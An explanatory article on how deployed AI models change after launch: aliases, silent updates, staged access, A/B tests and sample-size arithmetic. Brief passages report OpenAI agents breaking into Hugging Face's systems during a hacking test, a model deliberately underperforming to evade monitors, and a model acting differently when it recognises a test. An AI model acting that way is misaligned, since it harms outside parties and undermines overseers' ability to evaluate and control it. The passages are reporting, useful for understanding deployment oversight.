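# Staged rollouts, silent updates and rollbacks of deployed AI models

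## What a deployed model consists of and how it can change

A large language model is a program that produces text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer has fitted to data. Most people use these models through a service that the developer runs, either a chat product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. A developer that runs the service can keep changing the model after launch. It can give a new version to some users before others (a staged rollout), change how the system behaves without telling anyone (a silent update), or put an earlier version back (a rollback).

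Web companies do the same with ordinary software. It matters more with language models because people outside the company rely on safety tests of one particular version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that safety reports, and the rules based on them, assume a checkable link between the model tested and the model users get. The weights are only part of what would have to match. The served system, meaning everything that produces an answer for a user, also includes a router, a system prompt, a reasoning budget, safety classifiers, and the software and chips that run it. A change to any of these can change the answer.

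### One chat request, layer by layer

The model name that a user picks from a chat app's menu is a label, and the provider decides which version it refers to. The provider can switch the label to another version by changing the configuration, without any training. The switch can take effect immediately, and the public name stays the same.

A product sold under one model name may use a router, software that sends each message to one of several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the product combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's published report on the model's safety testing, the router chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit cues such as a request to think hard. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" model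 took over. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals from live use, such as how often users switched models by hand, so the same question could go to different models from week to week under one product name. Other products use a single model. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol gave paying chat users both quick and slow answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

The service also puts its own text, called the system prompt, before the user's. It contains instructions, such as what tone to use or when to search the web, and the model reads it together with the conversation. A provider can rewrite it about as fast as someone can edit a document, and the new wording applies from the next request. OpenAI describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in effect than further training. Outsiders generally cannot see the prompt in use, and the provider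 can revise it without changing the model's public name.

Developers train a model's weights in two broad phases. In pre-training, the longer and more expensive phase, they fit the weights to an enormous body of text until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The result is called a base model. In post-training, they use example answers, feedback and automatically scored tasks to shape how the model replies, what it refuses and how well it uses tools. Developers can repeat post-training on the same base model, so one base model can yield many releases.

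The *Change Log* for DeepSeek's API records that on 31 July 2026 the Chinese developer replaced the April preview of its V4-Flash model with a version of the same architecture and size, which it had "only re-post-trained". DeepSeek reported that, in its own tests of agent work (tasks in which a model acts through tools over many steps), the new version scored far higher than the preview of V4-Pro, the top model of the family. The new version came fourteen weeks after the preview it replaced, and customers who called the model "deepseek-v4-flash" got the new weights without changing their code.

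Post-training can also produce different models from the same design. In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale on the same day, both with 685 billion parameters (individual weights). According to the technical report, quoted in Willison (2025), *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on a mixture of reasoning, agent and human-alignment data, and Speciale on reasoning data alone.

The reasoning budget sets how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, and it can vary with every request. ChatGPT's paying users have had a slider for it since August 2026, and developers can set it in the API. Many developers never do, so the provider's default matters. OpenAI made "medium" the default when it released GPT-5.5 to developers in April 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The setting also affects what a safety report describes. For the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran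 its safety evaluations at the lowest deployed setting, because most use happens there, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper bound. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives both sets of results under one model name. A user who chooses a middle setting gets the same weights, but neither set of tests was run at that setting.

Safety classifiers are separate programs around the weights that check requests and answers and can block them. According to the same system card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without these system-level safeguards, and it did not perform as well as its predecessor on disallowed sexual content. OpenAI then added a safeguard outside the model, meant to stop graphic material from reaching users. A provider can tighten, loosen or replace such a filter without changing the weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps the weights behind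 a model identifier fixed but reserves the right to change the systems around them. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, these systems include the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities), and updates to them occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

The last component is the serving software, which runs the weights on specialised chips. Some changes to it should affect only speed. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated that the weights had not changed. Other changes affect the model's answers. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to developers, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations,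 but did not rename either model. A host can also quantize the weights, which means storing them in a less precise number format to save memory and time. The rounding can affect what the model writes.

### Snapshots and aliases

Developers who build on a model need a way to specify which version they want. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that the provider intends never to reassign. An alias is a stable name, often a product or family name, that the provider can point to a newer snapshot.

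The release behind an alias can change repeatedly. In their scorecard of provider disclosure, Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. The dates below come from DeepSeek's own log.

| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | Days since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | – |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 42 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 69 |
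| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 96 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 16 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 88 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 150 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 32 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 7 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 63 |

Some of these changes were large. DeepSeek reported that the March 2025 version scored 59.4 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 39.6, and that its Chinese writing style was closer to that of the company's reasoning model R1. A writing assistant built on "deepseek-chat" would have started producing different prose that day. In April 2026 DeepSeek moved the alias again, to V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July.

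Two names can also refer to the same weights. From September 2024, both "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-coder" led to DeepSeek V2.5, and from August 2025, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" were the same model with its reasoning mode off and on, respectively. Even a name with a version number can lead to a different version. After DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September 2026, it temporarily sent requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to the newer V4.1 Flash so that customers' software would not break.

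A developer cannot tell an alias from a snapshot by its name alone. In Anthropic's scheme, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is itself a snapshot, because the company changed its naming convention between the two. Anthropic's *Models overview*, in its 2025 wording, told developers to expect the older aliases to point to a new snapshot typically within a week of its release. OpenAI uses the word "snapshot" more loosely. Its documentation page *chat-latest* covers an alias that follows the model in ChatGPT. The page explains that snapshots let a developer lock in a version, but the only snapshot it lists is "chat-latest" itself, which OpenAI re-pointed on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026.

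A true snapshot is still useful because it fixes the weights, which are the biggest source of change. But the layers around the weights can continue to change.

### Four words for changing a system in use

In a staged rollout, a provider gives a new version to a growing group or share of users and decides at each step whether to continue. For example, according to OpenAI's *Release notes*, the company began gradually releasing GPT-6.1 Sol in two of its products on 29 September 2026, first to Pro subscribers and then to those on the Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans.

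An A/B test is an experiment in which the provider randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares measured outcomes. In early A/B tests of GPT-5's fast model, OpenAI found that sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) was less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. A provider can run a rollout and a test on the same traffic, but a rollout by subscription plan is a poor experiment because people who pay for the top plan already differ from other users.

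A silent update is a change that materially affects a model's behaviour but that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of an undisclosed change to a safety classifier, which counts even if the weights stay the same. By this definition, DeepSeek's ten releases were not silent, because the company logged each one with a version and a date. However, a customer who never read the log would have seen no change in the model's name.

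In a rollback, a provider returns users to an earlier version of a model after deploying a newer one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o.

### Why the chat app and the API can differ

People using a chat product want pleasant, well-judged answers and will put up with a change of style, but a small change in formatting can break a company's software that reads the model's output through an API. Providers therefore tune and update the chat and API models separately, so the same name can refer to different versions.

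On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ordinary ChatGPT chats but left the July version running in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks. OpenAI said it did this because it had optimised the update for everyday conversation. Both versions were called GPT-5.6 Sol, so the system card distinguished them by month. The same day, OpenAI re-pointed "chat-latest" in the API to the newest model in ChatGPT, but recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to developers for production use. Developers who wanted the version used in ordinary chats apparently had to request "chat-latest" instead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

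In July 2026, DeepSeek updated V4-Flash only in its API and noted that the models in its app and on its website were unchanged.

The app and the API would behave differently even with identical weights, because a chat app has more components around the model. DeepSeek's app combines the model with web search, file reading and safety checks. In November 2026, the company made these features, including the safety checks, available to API customers as options that developers have to switch on. Other companies that resell a model add their own layers. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while Abraham and Bucknall found no such default in OpenAI's own API. A test run through one channel is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in another.

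### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Everything so far concerns hosted models, which stay on computers the provider controls. Some developers also publish the weights. DeepSeek released V3.2 as a download of about 690 gigabytes under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and modify it, while also running the model on its own chat site, as Willison noted.

After publishing V3.2, DeepSeek could still replace the model on its own site whenever it liked, but it could not change copies on other people's machines. It can publish a better version and urge people to switch, but it could not recall the existing copies even if it found a dangerous flaw. Anyone who keeps the file has a fixed snapshot of the model, including its faults.

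Most people who use downloadable models, however, rent them from a hosting company, which controls the served system and can update it silently. According to Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models*, customers can use a ready-made API or deploy the models themselves. The same published weights can behave differently from one host to the next. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hosting company Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed four-bit format, while its competitor Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study of safety testing on deployed systems, found that the behaviour of DeepSeek V3 varied with the service that ran it, though the public record did not allow a firm attribution to any one cause.

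Hosts also decide for themselves when to retire a model. DeepSeek moved "deepseek-chat" off V3.1 in September 2025, but Baseten, an American hosting company, kept selling shared access to V3.1 until June 2026. In *Model Deprecation (DeepSeek v3.1, MiniMax m2.5)*, Baseten then invited customers who wanted the old weights to ask for a dedicated deployment.

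## Choosing who gets a new model first

A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them, so it has to judge the danger before anyone downloads them. OpenAI dealt with this problem in 2019 by releasing GPT-2, an early large language model, in stages and studying the effects between stages.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model.

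| Date | Largest version open to everyone | What OpenAI did or reported at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million parameters | Withheld the larger versions for fear of misuse |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Offered the two larger versions to research partners |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | Reported on its partners' first studies |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Reported no strong evidence of misuse so far |

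During the waiting periods between releases, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a scale up to 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The 774-million version was already public, so OpenAI took the small increase from that version to the largest as a reason to release the largest. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

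The finding of no strong evidence of misuse is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had given the public only the smaller versions until November, and people who post machine-written spam have no reason to report it. OpenAI also could not control how long the delay lasted. On 22 August, two days after the third step, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, so for the last eleven weeks anyone could download a close substitute for the model OpenAI was withholding.

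A developer that hosts its model can end access at any time. It can therefore stage a release by choosing who may send requests and with which safeguards switched on, rather than by choosing how large a model to give away.

### From employees to the public

Most developers now give a new model to their own employees first, then to outside evaluators, selected partners, paying customers and finally everyone. The groups often overlap, and companies sometimes skip one.

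Employees use a new model on long, real tasks and can describe a fault in technical detail. But they are few, they know roughly what the model is for, and they seldom try to abuse it. Internal use can also affect people outside the company, because a model that acts through tools can reach other people's computers. In 2026, with no customer involved, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, a check for unauthorised or harmful behaviour, before employees could use such a model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). For the next version, GPT-6.2, the company also built Control Room, a central system that watches the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda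 en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment.

Outside evaluators bring specialist skills and some independence, though they may disagree with the developer or with each other. According to thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the system card, OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. On hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, but the security firm Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

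A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, at least when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. A short evaluation may therefore miss what the model would do in ordinary use. Evaluations also carry risks for people outside them. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Phone owners are at risk until the maker fixes such a flaw.

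Selected partners try the model in their own businesses. For example, the design company Canva ran GPT-6 Astra across its internal systems before launch, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026). The developer learns whether the model can handle real files and deadlines, and whether the safeguards interfere with the work. It learns much less about abuse, because a company with a contract and a reputation to protect has little reason to attack its supplier. The partner accepts the risk of errors, but its customers also bear that risk and may not know it.

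Releasing the model to paying customers brings far more varied requests. It also brings attackers, since anyone with a bank card can subscribe. Opening the model to everyone adds people who cannot or will not pay, and raises use enough to reveal very rare failures. By then the risk falls on users and on the people they affect, who never chose to use the model.

### Testing under a code name

Some developers also test a model on the public before launch without saying who made it. On Chatbot Arena, a comparison site later renamed LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models. In late April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot", which was not the 2019 model GPT-2, appeared there, and visitors spent two weeks guessing where it came from. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, an employee confirmed that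 the company had been testing a version of it on the site as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot".

Visitors see no brand name, so they judge the model only by its answers, and the developer gets thousands of opinions from people it did not choose. But the votes mostly reflect first impressions of short exchanges. A visitor who prefers the more flattering answer will vote for it, and the developer learns little about accuracy or how the model behaves over a long task. Visitors also don't know which company trained the model, so they cannot look up its safety report.

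The version on the site may differ from the one the developer later releases. In April 2025 Meta publicised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked far lower. Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 launch. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if no variant is better than the others. If the scores of 27 equally good variants differed only by normally distributed measurement error, the top score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

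### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. This was a limited preview, in which selected organisations or users get access before the launch to all customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the US government asked for it. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

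About 20 organisations got access to GPT-5.6, all with US government approval, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials approved organisations case by case and wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile users had the model. The criteria for approval were unclear.

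OpenAI also had its own reason to go slowly. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. That kept it below Critical, the top level for dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI noted that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

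During the preview, partners used the models through the API and Codex, and OpenAI watched how its safeguards affected normal work. If a classifier detects possible misuse partway through an answer, the service can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and then withhold it. A security engineer repairing a flaw may trigger the same pause as an attacker exploiting it, because the two requests can look alike at first. Twenty organisations can tell a developer how often that happens to them, but they are a poor test of whether the safeguards stop a determined attacker. OpenAI relied on specialist testers and more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks to test that.

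The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, according to an Axios report cited in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available, meaning any eligible customer could use it, on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. It kept the safeguards strict. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models, and users of ChatGPT and Codex could retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The company planned to continue the adjustments it had begun in the preview, reducing the safeguards' effect on harmless users as it learned from wider use.

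### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic offered different models to different groups of customers. In April 2026 it shared Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity capabilities, with selected partners but not the public, The Information reported. In June it offered Fable 5 to all users and Mythos 5 only to selected partners.

Anthropic chooses which customers can use Mythos 5, and this acts as a safeguard because Anthropic can identify and cut off a partner that misuses the model. Fable 5 was released to everyone, so its protection depends more on the model's training and on the classifiers around it. Anthropic soon had to suspend Fable 5 under a government order that it disputed. The suspension was part of a confrontation that Fortune (2026) contrasted with OpenAI's voluntary limit.

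OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Daybreak, relies less on separate names. Members of its first tier, Daybreak Blue, get GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Ordinary customers get the safeguarded version under the same name, so anyone reading a test result for GPT-5.6 Sol needs to know which safeguards were on. The second tier, Daybreak Red, offers a separately named model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further to find unknown flaws and to refuse fewer risky requests.

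### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it tightened security around the model's development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had chained exploits so that opening a file in a well-protected browser led to commands running on the computer itself. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened its protections.

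OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and API customers "over the coming days", as quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). Notebookcheck reported that the rollout reached the Plus plan within a day, but only in ChatGPT Work and Codex. In ordinary chat, OpenAI called the model GPT-6 Pro and reserved it for the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, so Plus subscribers could not find it there.

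OpenAI held back the strongest cyber functions for longer. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and Daybreak Blue members were to follow. For everyone else, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more firmly. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploit-building scores OpenAI published, including 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, came from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so they reflect more capability than most customers can get from the product.

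OpenAI opened GPT-6.2 to paying customers faster than before, but with stricter default limits on cyber requests. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol launched in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers had access from launch day. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits hampered some legitimate research and made the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. At launch, it planned to reduce cyber refusals only for those with separate approval for Daybreak Red.

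Six days later, on 23 November, OpenAI began adding a version based on GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary chat for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, a few at a time, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2*. In company accounts, the administrator decided whether employees got it. People on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan stayed on GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI gave no date for a change. In October, by contrast, it had made GPT-6 available to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. Giving paying users access first seems unlikely to have been mainly a safety measure, because a subscription fee keeps out few attackers, though it helps pay for the computing.

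### Arguments for and against staged access

A small group can find common faults before they affect millions of people, but rarer faults require a larger group. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of answers, and answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would break its harassment policy. A test of 1,000 answers would have only an 8% chance of containing one. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 35,000 answers, which a few busy partners could produce. For a fault that occurs once in ten million answers, the same chance takes about 30 million answers, which only mass use supplies.

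This calculation assumes that early users ask the same kinds of things as later ones, which is usually not true. Twenty approved organisations working through an API and a coding tool will have few conversations about eating disorders or loneliness. OpenAI partly addresses this with what it calls deployment simulation. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with the old model, removes the last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and uses an automatic grader to look for violations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's real use, the typical error was a factor of 1.2.

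That is good accuracy for a test that exposes no users to the new model. But the simulation left out conversations with images and conversations from users who do not share their data for model improvement. Because it replaces only the last answer, it also cannot show how a person would react to the new model over an hour, or what new uses people would find for it.

Staging can also give defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tools. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that this advantage might shrink as models improve. The benefit is plausible, because in one internal test GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers.

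But the order in which customers got access gave defenders very little time. The first organisations had GPT-6 Astra roughly a day before the rollout reached Plus subscribers, and few software makers can find a flaw, fix it and distribute the repair in a day. Any lead defenders had came from the functions that OpenAI withheld from everyone else. That lead lasts only while the safeguards hold and no competitor offers similar capabilities without them. OpenAI met the same limit with GPT-2.

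Any such lead also means that others go without. OpenAI itself objected to the process behind the GPT-5.6 preview, arguing that it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". A small hospital's security team may need the model as much as a large technology company does, but is less likely to be on the list. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step because it expected this to be the quickest way to a broad release. Daybreak goes further towards meeting the objection, since it describes what each tier is for and recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. The GPT-5.6 preview had no equivalent, and organisations left out could not tell why, although the short wait of thirteen days reduced the harm to them.

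Staging is also of little use if the developer will release the model regardless of what it learns. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would be generally available "in the coming weeks" on the day the preview began, before the partners could have reported much. It named no finding that would postpone the launch. During the Astra rollout, it gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they waited, so a longer delay meant giving away more usage. OpenAI did not decide to stop after any of the limited external stages in the launches described here.

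OpenAI has stopped work earlier in the process. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed a larger training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Delay is easier at that stage because no customer has the model yet and few have planned around it. However, the decisions most likely to go against a release are then made inside the company, and outsiders have to rely on its account of them. A developer could make the later stages more credible by publishing, before a preview starts, which results would make it delay the release.

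## Testing an update on a share of users

An A/B test gives an update to randomly chosen users, so the developer can separate the update's effect from the habits of any particular group of customers. Web companies have long run such tests. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a standard textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, draws on experience at companies that each run more than 20,000 experiments a year.

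AI developers have adopted the method for chat models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs a small A/B test of a ChatGPT update once it has completed its safety checks and believes the update is an improvement. It then looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

### Keeping each user in one group

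A developer could draw lots every time someone opens the app. But then the same person would meet both versions in one week, and nobody could tell which of them made that person stay or leave. Companies therefore fix the group by arithmetic. A hash function turns the user's ID and the name of the experiment into a large number that looks random but always comes out the same. *A/B Testing*, a set of notes on experimental design, gives a rule of this kind. For whole percentages, user u gets the new version in experiment e if

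h(u, e) mod 100 < 100p

Here h is the hash function, "mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100, and p is the share of users to include. At p = 1%, only users whose remainder is 0 get the update. If the developer raises p to 5%, users with remainders 1 to 4 get it too, and the first group keeps it. Because the experiment's name goes into the calculation, a user's group in one test is unrelated to their group in the next.

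How long a user must stay in the same test group depends on the outcome being measured. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for improving a chatbot's prompt, measures whether people come back the next day, so each user stays in one group for a cycle of about 48 hours. The next cycle starts with a new random draw.

A fair comparison also needs everything except the update to stay the same. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes Microsoft's tests of a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. When the developers left the weights unchanged but stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that users had ignored, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. When they changed both the model and the editor's settings, dismissals fell by only 10.1%. If both change at once, developers could wrongly credit the model with a large improvement that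 came from the editor.

Some users try to switch groups during a test. In September 2025, Google ran a blind test on 29,000 active users of its internal coding tools, comparing the ordinary Gemini model with a version trained further for Google's own engineers. According to *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), people who got ordinary Gemini felt quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get the specialised model back. If they succeed and the analysts still count them in the ordinary group, the difference between the models looks smaller than it is. Leaving them out also distorts the comparison, because the ordinary group then contains fewer of the people who cared most about which model they had.

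### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Before the test starts, the developer picks a target metric that the update should improve and several guardrail metrics that must not get worse. In the first stage of their project, Copilot's developers wanted faster suggestions and shorter model output. Their guardrails included how many suggestions users accepted or dismissed, and how much of the accepted text remained five minutes later. The new model cut the time to display a suggestion by 6.8% and shortened the model output by 58.9%, and none of the guardrails got significantly worse.

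A small test can miss a real decline, so a result of "not significantly worse" does not show that an update is no worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) addresses this by applying a non-inferiority test to guardrail metrics. The developer first chooses the largest decline it would accept, and the update passes only if the data rule out a larger one. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* acknowledges that a lack of significance does not show equivalence and describes a looser remedy, delaying deployment when the results are too uncertain.

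More metrics also mean more false alarms. If an update changes nothing, about five in every hundred metrics will still look significantly different at the usual 5% level. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to releasing ordinary software, recommends using no more than about a dozen metrics, partly because someone has to define acceptable behaviour for each one. LinkedIn watches more than a hundred and uses a stricter threshold to compensate. Microsoft's developers also corrected for the number of comparisons, after which the 10.1% drop in dismissed Copilot suggestions was no longer significant.

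A stopping rule sets when the developer may act on the results. If a developer checks an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate every day and stops at the first significant result, the actual rate will be far higher, because each check is another chance for noise to look significant. Sequential tests allow continuous checking by requiring stronger evidence at each check. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes one for the ride-hailing company Uber. The test compares core measures, such as app crashes and completed logins, between users with and without the new feature. If a measure gets significantly worse, the system alerts the engineers, and either they or the system can switch the feature off.

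LinkedIn's rule has three possible results at each step: expand, stop or keep waiting. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) defines the risk of a step roughly as the relative change in a metric, multiplied by the share of users the feature affects and by the share of traffic in the next step. The thresholds allow up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back one that is safe. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, LinkedIn expands anyway, relying on other systems to catch bad experiments quickly. Expanding by default would be a poor choice for a chat model, because systems that detect broken pages will not detect bad medical advice.

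### From 1% to everyone

The first step is meant to catch obvious damage. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that at 1% of users, a company is looking for something like a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, usually over a few hours to a day. The company needs more users to detect subtler changes.

A staged rollout also needs a control group at every step. Many software companies release an update first to employees, then to volunteers, then to everyone, and watch whether quality measures change after each release. But those measures also change with weekends, holidays and news. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, found that this kind of monitoring at Microsoft could reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more, whereas a randomised comparison could often detect changes below 1%. They recommend running an A/B test within each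 group.

LinkedIn usually releases an update to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users. The estimate of the update's effect is most precise at 50%, because its variance is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users with the new version. At 1% the variance is about 25 times higher. Xu and colleagues therefore advise moving through the early steps as soon as the risk looks small, then staying at 50% for at least a week. A one-day test would mostly measure the effect on heavy users, who are more likely to visit on any given day.

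*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tests every update to the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for a week, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old. Seven of the eight versions that followed the public launch in July 2024 increased use. The exception was V12. On prompts from real users, an automated model of user preferences had favoured V12's answers over the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. On prompts from internal testing, the same kind of model favoured V12 only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, V12 barely changed how many people used the characters and reduced how much they used them by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had trained V12 too closely to the automated score. It now treats an unusually high score, or a wide gap between the scores on the two sets of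 prompts, as a warning sign.

### How many users a test needs

Suppose that 5.0% of a chat app's users give at least one thumbs-down in a week, and the developer wants to know whether an update raises this to 5.1%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the test's power). The number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

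The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.050 and p₂ = 0.051, the first factor is about 7.85, the bracket is about 0.096, and the difference squared is one millionth, so each group needs about 750,000 users. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many.

A large chat service has more than enough users for this. One per cent of 500 million weekly users is 5 million people. With another 5 million as a control group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting even a rise from 5.00% to 5.04%.

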